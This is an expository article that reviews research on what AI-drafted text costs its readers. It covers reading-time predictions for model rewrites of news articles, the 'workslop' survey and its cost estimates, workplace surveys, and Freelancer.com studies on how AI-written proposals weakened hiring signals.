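When people read, their eyes jump from word to word and rest for about a fifth of a second at a time. An eye tracker (a camera that follows the gaze) records each rest. The time a reader spends on a word is the total of the rests on it, including those when the reader comes back to it. Psychologists use this time to estimate mental effort because people linger on words that are long, rare or unexpected. The measure is imperfect, since a reader may also linger out of interest, and somebody who races through a paragraph may have stopped thinking about it.

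Tracking people's eyes over nearly a thousand articles would take many volunteers, so Cekini and colleagues trained a model to predict reading times. They started with RoBERTa, an older language model that analyses text but does not write it, and trained it on existing eye-tracking recordings of native English speakers reading Guardian articles, an Agatha Christie novel and short encyclopedia entries. For each of almost 79,000 words in these texts, the model learned to predict the average time readers had spent on that word in that sentence.

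The researchers then tested the model on texts outside its training data. Readers of six other Guardian articles had averaged 193 milliseconds per word, and the model's estimate of a text's average was typically off by 15 milliseconds. On 55 short passages from an unrelated experiment, the average was 200 milliseconds and the typical error 16. An error of about 8 per cent is respectable, but it is more than four times the 3.5-millisecond difference found between rewrites and originals. Random errors largely cancel out over 496 pairs, whereas a systematic error would not. The researchers trained and tested the model only on human prose, so if people read machine-written prose faster or slower for reasons that human prose doesn't reveal, the predictions will not include that effect.

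### Shorter texts, slower words

The originals were 500 articles by 50 news writers, ten from each. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, to write a new article from each one in its own words, with the same facts and attributed statements, adding nothing from outside and leaving out nothing of substance. The model refused four as sensitive. The researchers used the other 496 rewrites without editing them.

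| Average per article | Original | Rewrite | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 511 | 496 | −2.7% |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms | +1.6% |
| Predicted total time | 117.1 s | 115.6 s | −1.2% |
| Characters per word | 4.95 | 5.25 | +6.1% |
| Frequency of the words in general English | 0.0073 | 0.0067 | −7.6% |
| Surprisal (how unexpected each word is) | 2.95 | 2.76 | −6.5% |

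The rewrites have fewer words, but each word takes slightly longer to read, so total reading time is nearly the same. Longer words are the clearest reason for the slower pace. The more a rewrite increased average word length, the more the time per word tended to rise, with a correlation of 0.59. Rarer words had a similar but weaker effect.

The rewrites used rarer words in more predictable places, which offset part of the delay. Predictability is measured by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word based on the words before it. An expected word has low surprisal even if it is rare. For example, "plaintiff" is uncommon in English but expected after "The judge ruled in favour of the". These correlations partly reflect the predictor itself, because it learned from people who slow down on long words and will predict slower reading wherever the words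 get longer.

The more a rewrite shortened an article, the more the time per word rose, probably because condensing removes short, common words first. Changing "the decision of the committee" to "the committee's decision", for example, raises the average time per word without making the phrase any harder. The change in total reading time also varied a good deal between pairs. If these changes follow a bell curve, nearly two in five rewrites would take longer to read than their originals.

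No one read these texts for the comparison, so it cannot show whether readers would have understood the rewrites as well as the originals, or how long they would have spent checking that the model had kept quotations accurate. The originals were professional journalism, which has fewer unnecessary words to cut than most office prose. The model was also instructed to add nothing, which ruled out padding.

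### A 150-word note at 600 words

The estimated speeds can be used to work out the case that those orders excluded. Suppose the manager's own note about the expenses software would have been 150 words long, and the model's page and a half is 600. At 229.9 milliseconds a word, her note takes 34.5 seconds to read. At 233.4, the model's memo takes 140. Each colleague spends about 106 seconds more, of which only two come from the slower pace of machine wording and the rest from the extra length. By the same arithmetic, a machine draft 1.5 per cent shorter than a human text takes no longer to read.

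Her twelve colleagues lose a total of 21 minutes, which is less than the 30 she saves. Counting only reading time, the group breaks even at about 17 readers. In the earlier version of this example, each colleague lost three minutes. Reading accounts for less than two of those, so the rest would have to be checking, such as walking down the corridor to ask about outstanding claims.

The calculation assumes that people read every word, but many won't. In *Fitting the Message to the Moment* (2025), a small study of model-written stress-management texts, one participant said that with longer messages they would "just skim through it".

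### Drafts that come out long

People who let a model draft whole messages send longer ones. Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues (2025), in *Content-Driven Local Response*, had 126 people answer e-mails on a phone, with a briefing on what each reply should say. Replies typed by hand averaged 303 characters, and replies from a tool that drafts the whole message averaged 536. Participants sent 78 per cent of those drafts without editing them.

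The extra text was roughly 40 words, or nine seconds of reading, while the sender finished 70 seconds sooner. For a message to one person, that is worthwhile. Some of the extra words were greetings and sign-offs, which nearly all the drafts had and some typed replies lacked. Missing content was a bigger problem. When participants had a model write the full reply without telling it anything, 49 per cent of the replies missed a key point of the briefing, against 13 per cent of the typed ones. A recipient can't tell this from the text, because most of the replies that missed the point were believable.

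Doctors have tried the same kind of tool on messages from patients. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, followed 122 physicians, 52 of whom received drafts. With drafts, replies were 18 per cent longer and physicians spent 22 per cent longer reading before they began to answer, but they did not spend significantly less time replying. Part of the extra reading fell on the sender, who had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. One doctor replaced a 103-word draft suggesting an X-ray for a sore elbow with a 59-word reply explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, which were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

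A longer reply may say more, so length alone doesn't show padding. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures padding by asking questions that have a short sufficient answer and counting only the characters beyond it. To do the same for memos, somebody would first have to write the shortest sufficient memo. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the length of answers to benchmark questions from models without a separate reasoning stage has grown about 2.2-fold each year. It also reports that when developers train chat models on human preferences, most of the apparent improvement comes from length rather than content.

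Asking a model to be brief helps, but *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) found that such requests controlled length better in some models than in others. A fixed target of about 200 words compressed answers to broad questions and lengthened some others.

### What readers understand and what they like

A model can make a text easier to understand when that is the task. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 4,563 people to read either difficult passages or versions that Google's Gemini had simplified while trying to keep all the information. Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2 per cent of the comprehension questions correctly, against 44.3 per cent for the originals, and found the task easier. The gain was 14.6 percentage points on biomedical articles, and there was still a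 gain when people could not look back at the text. This is good evidence that a model can simplify a text successfully, but the researchers excluded people with a background in the subject and refined their instructions to the model over 824 rounds, which few people do when they send a memo.

Eye tracking has so far given mixed evidence on whether machine-written text takes more effort to read. Researchers in Denmark had about a dozen adults read passages by Hans Christian Andersen, Karen Blixen and Søren Kierkegaard, along with imitations by Microsoft's Copilot. *Do not assume that text generated by artificial intelligence is interchangeable* (Brown, 2025) reports that readers' eyes rested more briefly on the imitations, as they do in skimming, but that their pupils widened for two of the three imitated authors, which suggests more effort. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces*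 (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as finding longer rests on the machine text. Until someone resolves this contradiction, the experiment is not evidence that machine text takes either more or less effort to read.

In their own experiment, Prajod and colleagues measured how disclosing AI use affects readers' attention. The 34 participants read news articles that a model had edited or partly generated. Those who saw a one-line notice that AI had been used looked longer and moved their eyes more than those who saw no notice. A detailed notice had no such effect. The researchers suggest that a short label leaves readers with an unanswered question. A manager who adds "written with AI" may therefore take up more of her colleagues' attention than if she said which sentences she had checked.

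People often prefer AI-written text when they don't know who wrote it. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants compared pairs of texts and judged the human one more readable only about 30 per cent of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was human. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) asked 20 specialists to compare passages from research papers with versions that GPT-3.5 had improved. The specialists rated the improved versions clearer and more exciting, although they expressed negative attitudes towards language models. The improved versions had longer words, as in Cekini and colleagues' news articles. Longer words also lower the usual readability scores, which have fallen at the journal Organization Science. A passage can therefore get a worse readability score even though experts find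 it clearer, but neither measure shows that they understood it better.

The same preference appears in fiction. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 people rated machine-written short stories 6 per cent higher for quality and 8 per cent higher for engagement than human ones. More than 86,000 people took a New York Times quiz, and 54 per cent preferred the machine's passages, according to SmarterX's *The New York Times Pitted AI Against Legendary Authors*. As FlowingData (2026) points out, the quiz used isolated short passages, which do not have to stay coherent over a longer text. University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) describes experiments in which readers with graduate training in creative writing usually preferred the human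 text when the model worked from instructions and a few examples. Their preference shifted sharply towards the AI text once the researchers had trained the model further on an author's books.

Whether readers like a story is a fair test of it, because people read stories for pleasure. But they read a memo to find out what to do, and they may enjoy its smooth sentences and still overlook the date.

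### Engagement on LinkedIn

The largest study of readers' reactions comes from LinkedIn. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) used a detector to score 995,629 posts from June 2025 to February 2026 on a scale of 0 to 1, according to how heavily AI appeared to have shaped them. When they compared posts by the same author, a post that scored 0.1 higher was 3 per cent longer and got 1.5 per cent more engagement, meaning reactions such as likes plus comments. Length accounted for about 60 per cent of the link between AI and engagement, and having fewer web links for another 34 per cent.

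The detector wrongly put 6.6 per cent of posts from before ChatGPT in its most machine-like class. The study is also correlational, and authors who badly want a post to spread may both use AI and try harder in other ways.

Even if AI causes the extra engagement, readers may not have spent their time well. Wu and colleagues counted reactions and comments, which do not measure how long people read or whether they learned anything. A post twice as long as its author's others drew 24 per cent more engagement. If the same people read both to the end, the longer one took them twice as long, so engagement per minute of reading was 38 per cent lower. Posts that asked for comments got roughly 60 per cent more of them. One such post promised to send readers something if they commented "TRUST", and each of those comments counted as much as a thoughtful reply.

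Wu and colleagues acknowledge that engagement does not show quality, and that AI may help individual authors while making the site worse for everyone. Authors whose AI scores rose noticeably from the first half of their posting history to the second wrote 23 per cent more words in total and got 5.6 per cent more engagement per post. They can see their likes but not how long people spend reading, so they have an incentive to keep writing at that length.

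## The workslop survey: recipients' estimates of the time they lose

The best-known figures for the time readers lose, including time spent checking, are office workers' own estimates. In August and September 2025, BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, and the Stanford Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. They published the results that September in a Harvard Business Review article that popularized the word "workslop".

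BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40 per cent of respondents had received workslop in the previous month, and that workers estimated it made up 15.4 per cent of the work reaching them. Recipients estimated that each incident took them an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes. Another company page, BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"*, gives 1 hour and 51 minutes from 1,004 respondents, presumably because the researchers had removed some answers. It also reports that 54 per cent of managers had received workslop, compared with 38.5 per cent of non-managers.

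MacLellan (2025), in *AI promised to revolutionize productivity*, quotes a project manager whose supervisor had sent poor work. The manager felt uncomfortable asking the supervisor to redo it and did the work instead, which delayed other projects. A loss of two hours is easy to believe in a case like that.

### What counted as workslop

The survey described workslop to respondents without using the word, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025). The blogger Jason Collins quotes the description in *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (2025). The survey asked respondents whether they had received content that they believed to be AI-generated and that "looks like it completes a task at work" but was unhelpful, of low quality "and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". A note added that such content might be overly long, hard to read or fancy,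 or might sound different from normal.

This is wider than the published definition, under which workslop lacks the substance to advance a task. A correct and useful document would count as workslop if its recipient felt that the sender had not tried. The 40 per cent therefore includes both people who lost time and people who objected to the sender's lack of effort, which is the complaint behind Oxide's rule that writers owe their readers effort.

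Recipients also had to guess whether senders had used AI, because many senders hide it. The University of Melbourne's *AI ‘workslop’ is creating unnecessary extra work* describes a survey of 32,352 workers in 47 countries, in which 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used AI and 55 per cent had passed off AI material as their own. So recipients probably missed some AI use. They probably also blamed AI for some bad work that people had written unaided, as readers of Airbnb profiles did, and nobody knows which error is larger. In BetterUp's survey, 53 per cent admitted that some of what they sent might be workslop, but only 40 per cent had noticed receiving any. Either much of it goes unnoticed or it goes mostly to relatively few people, such as managers.

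The survey also asked recipients of workslop what they thought of the sender. Of these, 54 per cent thought the sender less creative than before, 50 per cent less capable, 49 per cent less reliable and 42 per cent less trustworthy. About a third were less willing to work with that person again. Readers who spot careless AI use apparently treat it as evidence about ability as well as care, so polish that used to help a writer can now count against them. But respondents had just recalled a piece of work they considered bad, which would lower anyone's opinion of its author a little, and the survey did not ask a matching question about bad memos that colleagues had written by hand. Collins also points out that about a tenth of respondents said workslop made their colleagues seem more creative, capable and intelligent, which Collins suspects reflects careless answering.

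### The $9 million

BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month for each affected employee, and at more than $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people. Built In, a site about technology jobs, reports that the researchers turned hours into money using respondents' own salaries, and took 41 per cent as the share of employees affected. The sum is then:

$186 × 0.41 × 10,000 × 12 = $9.15 million

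With the published 40 per cent, the yearly total comes to $8.9 million. The loss of $186 a month applies only to "affected" employees, but several retellings drop that word, including one of BetterUp's own. If every employee lost that much, the total would be $22 million.

The hours are harder to reconcile with the survey's other figures. At $35 an hour, an incident of 1 hour and 56 minutes costs about $68, so a monthly cost of $186 implies fewer than three incidents. If those are 15.4 per cent of the work a person receives, the total is about 18 pieces a month, or less than one per working day. This is possible if respondents had only reports and slide decks in mind, but the question also mentioned e-mails and code. Someone who receives five pieces of work a day gets about 105 a month, of which 16 would be workslop. At nearly two hours each, those would take 31 hours and cost about $1,090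 a month.

The most likely explanation is that respondents based their estimate of the share on everything they receive, and their estimate of the time on the incidents they remember. Most bad e-mails take a minute to skim and delete, and people rarely remember them a month later. If this explanation is right, the two averages cover different sets of material, and multiplying them would greatly overstate the loss.

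Collins says the time question covered the whole past month. If 1 hour and 56 minutes were a monthly total, $186 would imply pay of $96 an hour, or about $200,000 a year, so BetterUp must have used a larger number of hours. The researchers' later paper, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports that 38 per cent of 962 desk workers had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. Its other percentages are so close to the earlier ones that it probably uses the same answers after more cleaning. Even at 3.4 hours, $186 implies pay of $55 an hour, or $114,000 a year, which seems high for an average desk worker. At $35 an hour, the monthly cost is $119, and the 10,000-person organisation loses $5.4 million a year.

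### Two hours or twenty minutes

BetterUp calls the $9 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because it leaves out damaged relationships and staff turnover, but the estimate also leaves out factors that would lower it. Collins's main objection is that the survey has no comparison with what the same colleagues would have sent without AI. People who now send careless AI work may well have sent careless work before, and Collins has spent more than two hours a month fixing such work done without AI. Collins adds that the survey covered only the bad AI work that people noticed and none of the good work they benefited from, so it cannot show whether AI lowered productivity.

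BetterUp says on one of its pages that a workslop incident took about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work themselves. Alex Liebscher, a BetterUp scientist, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that it took about 20 minutes more than if the sender "hadn't used AI to begin with". Neither explains how the survey worded the question, and their descriptions suggest different comparisons.

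In Liebscher's wording, the recipient would have spent more than an hour and a half reading the work and building on it anyway, and AI added 20 minutes. The team then loses time only if AI saved the sender less than 20 minutes, and few people would use it for a substantial report if it saved so little. BetterUp's wording could also mean that the job would have taken the sender an hour and a half and took the recipient nearly two hours. In that case the recipient lost the whole time, because the sender had passed the job on, and the team lost 20 minutes plus whatever time the sender spent on the useless draft.

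On either reading the employer's loss is far below the headline. Counting only the 20 extra minutes cuts it by about five sixths.

| Assumptions | Yearly cost for 10,000 employees |
|---|---|
| $186 a month for 41% of staff (BetterUp's sum) | $9.2 million |
| 3.4 hours a month at $35 an hour, for 38% of staff | $5.4 million |
| BetterUp's sum, counting 20 minutes of each incident | $1.6 million |

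The comparison is itself a guess, because a respondent would have to imagine a document that nobody wrote and estimate how long it would have taken. If two such estimates differ by 20 minutes, the true difference could easily be zero or an hour. Still, it is the only figure from the survey that addresses the employer's question, and BetterUp left it out of its summary for employers.

According to the same summary, trust within a team "reduces workslop by 61%" and a confident attitude to AI halves it. Both claims rest on correlations in a single survey, and BetterUp offers to develop both qualities in its clients' staff. That commercial interest is a reason to give more weight to the survey's net figure than to its gross one, though the answers may still be accurate.

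The survey may understate the loss in one respect, because it leaves out losses too small for anyone to remember. None of the manager's twelve colleagues would report her memo about expenses software as an incident, but losses like theirs may be much more common than the two-hour kind.

### What recipients at Microsoft object to

A survey that describes bad AI work before asking about it will prompt some people to report it. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) asked a more open question in *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees about good colleagues, and in July and August 2026 they e-mailed a survey to a random sample of 20,000. After discarding incomplete and careless responses, they had 1,534, mostly from people who used AI several times a day. The survey mainly covered the qualities people want in human and AI co-workers,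 but it ended with an optional question about what counts as good and bad practice "when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches you".

The researchers could classify 991 of the answers. They approved a list of themes and had three AI models sort the answers into them, keeping a label only when at least two models agreed. In 187 answers, or 18.9 per cent, people described senders who saved themselves work and left the recipient to check claims, cut through excess length or redo the task. One person objected to colleagues who cause "more work understanding what they're sending than they spent creating it", which is close to the definition of slop that Furze discusses. Another asked colleagues to assume that anyone who sends them a question has already asked an AI model. A third said a colleague had summarised their document with AI and then asked them whether the summary was correct.

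Nearly one in five respondents (18.9 per cent) raised the transfer of work without any prompting, at a company that sells AI tools and among people who use them all day. The figure does not measure how often this happens, because the question was about good and bad practice and some people may have condemned a habit they had never met. The question was also open-ended, so the other four fifths may have had the same complaint but written about something else.

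By far the most common demand, made in 630 answers (63.6 per cent), was that senders read and check AI-supported work before passing it on. In 216 answers, people said that senders should understand the work well enough to explain and answer for it. People asked senders to disclose AI use in only 118 answers, and to keep their own voice in the text in only 59. These numbers suggest that most of Microsoft's staff would side with those who judge a text by whether its sender reviewed it, and that few would support Oxide's stricter rule for e-mails.

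Some recipients had noticed that polish now hides a lack of review. One described receiving a finished-looking draft whose "confident tone hides that nobody has checked the specifics", so the recipient has to catch errors without any warning that there may be some. Fourteen people also complained about labels asking the reader to verify AI-generated content, and one felt that the sender was subcontracting the work. Such a label is honest, and it is believable in the sense used in cheap-talk theory, but it leaves the recipient to do the checking.

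People liked colleagues to use AI to express themselves more clearly or to pull the main themes out of disorganized e-mails and recorded calls. They accepted AI-assisted work outside a colleague's usual skills as long as the colleague could judge the result. Seventeen were happy to receive rough AI output if the sender said how rough it was, for example by calling it a quick prototype and naming what they would check next. Fifty rejected special disclosure of AI use or thought that the real lapse was failing to use AI.

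One respondent admitted to dumping work into AI "because they tell me to". In BetterUp's survey, 41 per cent said their leaders had encouraged AI use without explaining how or why. An employer that tracks how much its staff use AI, but not how much time their colleagues spend on the results, should expect more work to be dumped into AI.

### What senders save

Senders report saving more time than recipients report losing. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. A third of the workers used AI at least monthly and said it saved them an hour or more a week. The 9 per cent of all workers who reported saving eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved.

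These shares give a minimum for the average time saved. If the 9 per cent saved exactly eight hours each and the remaining 24 per cent exactly one, the average across all workers, including those who never use AI, would be 0.96 hours a week, or about four hours a month. The losses in Liebscher and colleagues' survey, averaged over everyone in the same way, are 3.4 × 0.38, or about 1.3 hours a month. Reported savings are therefore at least three times reported losses.

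The comparison is rough. The surveys are a year apart, and one covers all workers while the other covers only desk workers. The savings come from every use of AI, including analysis and programming, but the losses come only from bad work that colleagues sent.

Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, analysed an anonymous survey of 412 employees at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Of the 299 who answered the question about colleagues' material, 55 per cent had handled some that they suspected was AI-generated, and they lost a mean of 1.6 hours a week to it. That is about seven hours a month, twice the American figure, but this question covered any suspected AI material, not only the bad kind. Technical staff also rated the AI coding agents they used, and in 91 per cent of these ratings they said the agent had saved them time that week, with a median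 saving of ten hours.

The comparison of ten hours saved with 1.6 lost isn't decisive, because only 23 per cent of those ratings mentioned using the agent for writing. Most of the saving is unrelated to memos and reports, and a company could keep it while asking people to write their own e-mails. People who feel quicker may also be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial of early 2025 tools in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI but thought they had been faster. Tools have improved enormously since, so the 19 per cent is out of date, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

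JetBrains' records allow a partial check of the reported time savings. Agarwal and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks with one another and found that a week with twice the usual use of agents, measured by the volume of text going to and from the model, had about 10 per cent more commits (saved changes to the company's code). The data are compatible with an increase of anywhere from 2 to 25 per cent. An increase of 10 per cent is small for a tool that reportedly saves a quarter of the working week. But many engineers used the agents for research, planning and experiments that leave no trace in the code, and in 59 per cent of ratings they named learning that had not yet produced anything tangible. Time saved also differs from output gained, because people can spend the hours they save on something new.

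For writing itself, the measured savings are smaller. In the phone experiment by Zindulka and colleagues, the time a sender saved on an e-mail would be used up once eight people had read it. The physicians with drafted replies saved no significant time. Neither study timed the checking a recipient does afterwards, which is where workslop causes harm. Nobody seems to have timed a sender and a recipient on the same piece of office work, with and without AI.

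Some people can end up worse off even when the total time saved is large. At JetBrains, 73 per cent of team leads had handled suspected AI material, compared with 50 per cent of other staff, and the leads reported no more benefit from AI than anyone else. The question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool, so the total did not subtract the time leads spent on other people's drafts.

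## Cover letters on Freelancer.com before and after AI

If AI has made good applications a worse guide to ability, employers may be hiring the wrong people. Two teams of economists have studied whether this has happened, using detailed records from Freelancer.com, where people around the world bid for small remote jobs.

### What the site records

Employers on Freelancer.com post a short description of a task, such as repairing a web page, with a price range. Freelancers apply with a bid (the price they want for the whole job) and a proposal (a cover letter of about 90 words). The site ranks applications mainly by each freelancer's past work and ratings, and the employer hires one applicant or nobody. In April 2023 the site gave many of its paying members a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the freelancer's profile. Employers cannot see who used it.

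Galdin and Silbert obtained Freelancer.com's internal data on about 61,000 coding jobs and the 2.7 million applications they attracted. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The data include every bid and proposal, any use of the button, the winner, and the star rating the employer gave afterwards. Click records show when a freelancer first opened a job post and when the application arrived, and the time between the two is roughly how long the freelancer spent reading the post and writing. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, that time averaged a minute and a half.

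The two economists used a language model to score tailoring, meaning how well an application responds to the particular job post. The model answered nine questions about each proposal with 0, 1 or 2. Five concern tailoring, such as whether the freelancer understood the goal and offered a plan or a useful question. The other four concern relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The tailoring questions count double, and a proposal scores zero on them if it is almost identical to another by the same freelancer. The total runs from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores differed from a person's no more than two people's scores differed from each other.

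One employer wanted an online shop where customers could choose the colours of a blanket and upload their own photos. A freelancer who spent 33 seconds on the application promised to build what the employer needed, listed some programming languages and scored 6. Another spent just over two minutes, described the choices customers would have, and asked whether to adapt the shop's design or write a private app. That proposal scored 14.8 despite its shaky English.

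### What a tailored proposal was worth

Before ChatGPT, a proposal that was one standard deviation (about 3 points) more tailored improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. The average bid was about $149. The figure was $26.92 when Galdin and Silbert used only the five tailoring questions, and $6.58 when they used only the four general questions. Employers put much more value on evidence that the freelancer had engaged with their job than on good writing.

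Employers had reason to value tailored proposals. When the same freelancer spent twice as long on an application, its tailoring score rose by an average of 0.4 points, a difference small enough that a single proposal was a noisy guide to the time spent on it. Among 8,185 hired freelancers, those who scored three points higher on tailoring were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with five stars. Controlling for time spent shrank that link by about 40 per cent, and time itself strongly predicted five-star finishes. Much of a proposal's value therefore lay in showing that someone had spent two minutes on it, which makes it a costly signal in Spence's sense, although the effort was small.

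These results cover only freelancers who got the job. Those hired despite a weak proposal probably had another advantage that isn't recorded in the data, so the true link between tailoring and good work was probably stronger than measured.

### After the button

The last four months of the data, from late March 2024, show how far the signal had weakened.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
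|---|---|---|
| Average score (0 to 18) | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Cut in bid equivalent to one standard deviation more tailoring | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Cut in bid equivalent to one standard deviation more reputation | $27.96 | $46.24 |
| Added chance of a five-star finish for 3 more points | 5 percentage points | none |

Proposals written with the button averaged 11.9, a score that few freelancers had reached before. One freelancer used it to apply for a job building a car finance website and, after 31 seconds, sent a proposal that scored 14.8, the same as the two-minute proposal for the blanket shop. Another spent more than two minutes on the same job without the button and scored 10.9. Scores spread out more after AI than before, so employers could still tell proposals apart, but they could learn little from the differences about the people who sent them.

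Among proposals written with the AI button, those that took longer to write tended to score lower. When the same freelancer took twice as long, the score fell by about 0.2 points. A generated draft already covers most of the requirements in the job post, so perhaps editing could hardly raise its score and often lowered it. Time spent still predicted whether a job would finish with a five-star rating almost as well as it had before the button. Freelancers who spent more time on their proposals still tended to do better work, but the proposals no longer showed which freelancers they were.

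Employers still favored tailored cover letters to some extent after tailoring had stopped predicting results. The 2024 figures cover only 1,659 hired freelancers, but that is enough to rule out a link between tailoring and results anywhere near as strong as before. Most employers hire on the site only occasionally, so they may have been slow to notice the change. They may also enjoy dealing with someone who seems to have read their post.

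Employers also had more to read. Average applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, and the average proposal grew from 89 words to 111. Galdin and Silbert estimate from clicks and rankings that employers looked at about 17 applications per job, up from 12. Reading them at the speed that Cekini and colleagues predicted for news articles would take a little over seven minutes instead of four. More applications also went unread. AI was probably not the only reason for the extra applications, because the number of newcomers also rose. The share of applications from people who had never won a job on the site went from 13 to 21 per cent.

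### A simulated market without signals

Comparing the market before and after AI cannot show who lost from the weaker signal, because AI may also have changed the jobs on offer and how well freelancers do them. Galdin and Silbert therefore modelled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated what would have happened if proposals had given employers no information and everything else had stayed the same.

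In the model, a freelancer chooses a bid and an amount of effort to maximise

expected gain = chance of being hired × (bid − cost of doing the job) − cost of writing the proposal

More able freelancers find it easier to put a given amount of effort into writing. Employers prefer able freelancers and low bids, but they see only the bid, the proposal and facts such as the freelancer's country and reputation.

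Nobody can observe a freelancer's ability or the cost of doing the job, so the economists infer both from the freelancer's choices. Suppose a freelancer bids $150 with a 2 per cent chance of winning, and each extra dollar would reduce that chance by 0.02 percentage points. Bidding a dollar more would bring in 2 cents on average. At the best bid, the lower chance of winning must lose the same amount, so the freelancer must gain $100 from winning. The job therefore costs them $50 in time and trouble. If another minute on the proposal would raise the chance of winning by half a percentage point, that minute is worth 50 cents, and a freelancer who stops after two minutes must find that the next one costs 50 cents. If someone else with the same prospects stops after 30 seconds, writing must cost that person four times as much, and the model treats them as less able.

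By this method, employers were willing to pay $52 more for a freelancer whose ability was one standard deviation higher. More able freelancers also tended to have slightly higher costs, presumably because they had better alternatives.

In the simulated market without signals, employers have to assume each applicant is as able as the average person with the same country, reputation and time of arrival. Freelancers in the top fifth for ability are hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Applicants who cannot show ability have to compete on price, and the average winning bid falls by 5 per cent, from $108 to $103. Able freelancers with high costs have the largest drop in hires, at 24 per cent.

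In this simulation, freelancers as a group lose 4 per cent of their surplus, meaning what they earn beyond the cost of the work and the writing. Employers gain less than 1 per cent, since they get worse work but pay less for it. Able freelancers fare much worse than employers, and total surplus falls by only 1 per cent because less able freelancers also tend to have lower costs.

The model's results depend heavily on its measure of ability, which it infers from the time people chose to spend on a proposal. But a freelancer with a free afternoon or a strong wish for a particular job would also spend longer. The published estimates imply that a freelancer one standard deviation more able than another would find the same writing effort about thirty times less burdensome, and skill alone is unlikely to vary that much. The measure still has some value, since freelancers whom the model rates as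 more able did finish more jobs with five stars.

The result for employers leaves out their reading time, because the model assumes that looking at an application takes no time or effort. The simulation also removes the signal completely, whereas real employers in 2024 still valued tailoring at more than half of its earlier dollar value.

The changes on the site are only partly consistent with the simulation. Winning bids fell by about 5 per cent between the two periods, from $113 to $108, but the number of applicants per job more than doubled, which would lower prices on its own. The share of jobs that employers filled was 97 per cent of its earlier level, and the share of those jobs that freelancers completed was 99 per cent of its earlier level. These figures do not show that employers were hiring many more poor workers, though freelancers can complete a job and still do it badly.

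### Freelancers with and without the tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied the same site over a shorter period and looked for actual effects instead of simulating them. It used 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs between January and September 2023. It measured tailoring by how much vocabulary the proposal shared with the job post, giving more weight to rarer words. This is simpler than asking a model to grade proposals, but it can be misleading. For a job adding a scrolling section to a website, a polished proposal written with the button scored 0.354, and a two-line one that ended "Plz chat now bro!" scored 0.339.

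Only members on certain paid plans had the button, so the economists compared how proposals changed after its launch among 3,853 freelancers who had it and 14,395 who did not. Access raised the average tailoring score by 19 per cent. Many freelancers with access rarely pressed the button, so the estimated effect of using it was much larger, at about 160 per cent.

Freelancers with the button sent about 19 applications in each week they were active, while the others sent about two. But the two groups' tailoring scores had been similar and had followed similar trends before the launch. A bigger problem is that OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, so the comparison works only if the effect of GPT-4 had settled by then. The tailoring result holds up even if that assumption is somewhat wrong. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private conversation that the employer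 starts with an applicant) by 5 per cent, but that result does not hold up in the same way.

The AI writing tool helped weak writers most. Freelancers whose earlier proposals had been one standard deviation more tailored than average gained about half as much. Under costly signaling theory, employers should then learn less from proposals.

After Freelancer.com launched its AI writing button, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 per cent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. For proposals written with the button, the link with callbacks weakened by 70 per cent, so employers may have recognised some of them. It also weakened by 36 per cent for proposals written without the button. Some of those probably came from ChatGPT, which neither research team could detect, but the rest came from people who had written their own proposals and now got less credit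 for doing so.

The link fell by 51 per cent for employers who had hired on the site shortly before the launch and by 29 per cent for the others. The first group probably noticed the change more easily because they knew what proposals used to be like.

Most users of the button barely edited its drafts, and sent over three quarters of them within a minute. Comparing applications by the same freelancer, Cui and colleagues found that about three more minutes of editing was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, when the average chance was 0.44 per cent. This supports the view that review by the sender matters more than who wrote the draft, though people probably take more care over jobs that suit them, and would have won more of those anyway.

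### Whether work histories can replace the letter

Employers gave more weight to work histories as they gave less to tailoring. In Cui and colleagues' data, the link between callbacks and a freelancer's reputation score, which summarises past jobs and reviews, grew by 22 per cent. The link with final offers did not change, so employers seem to have used work histories mainly to decide whom to talk to. Galdin and Silbert estimate that, over a longer period, the value of a better reputation also rose, from $28 to $46.

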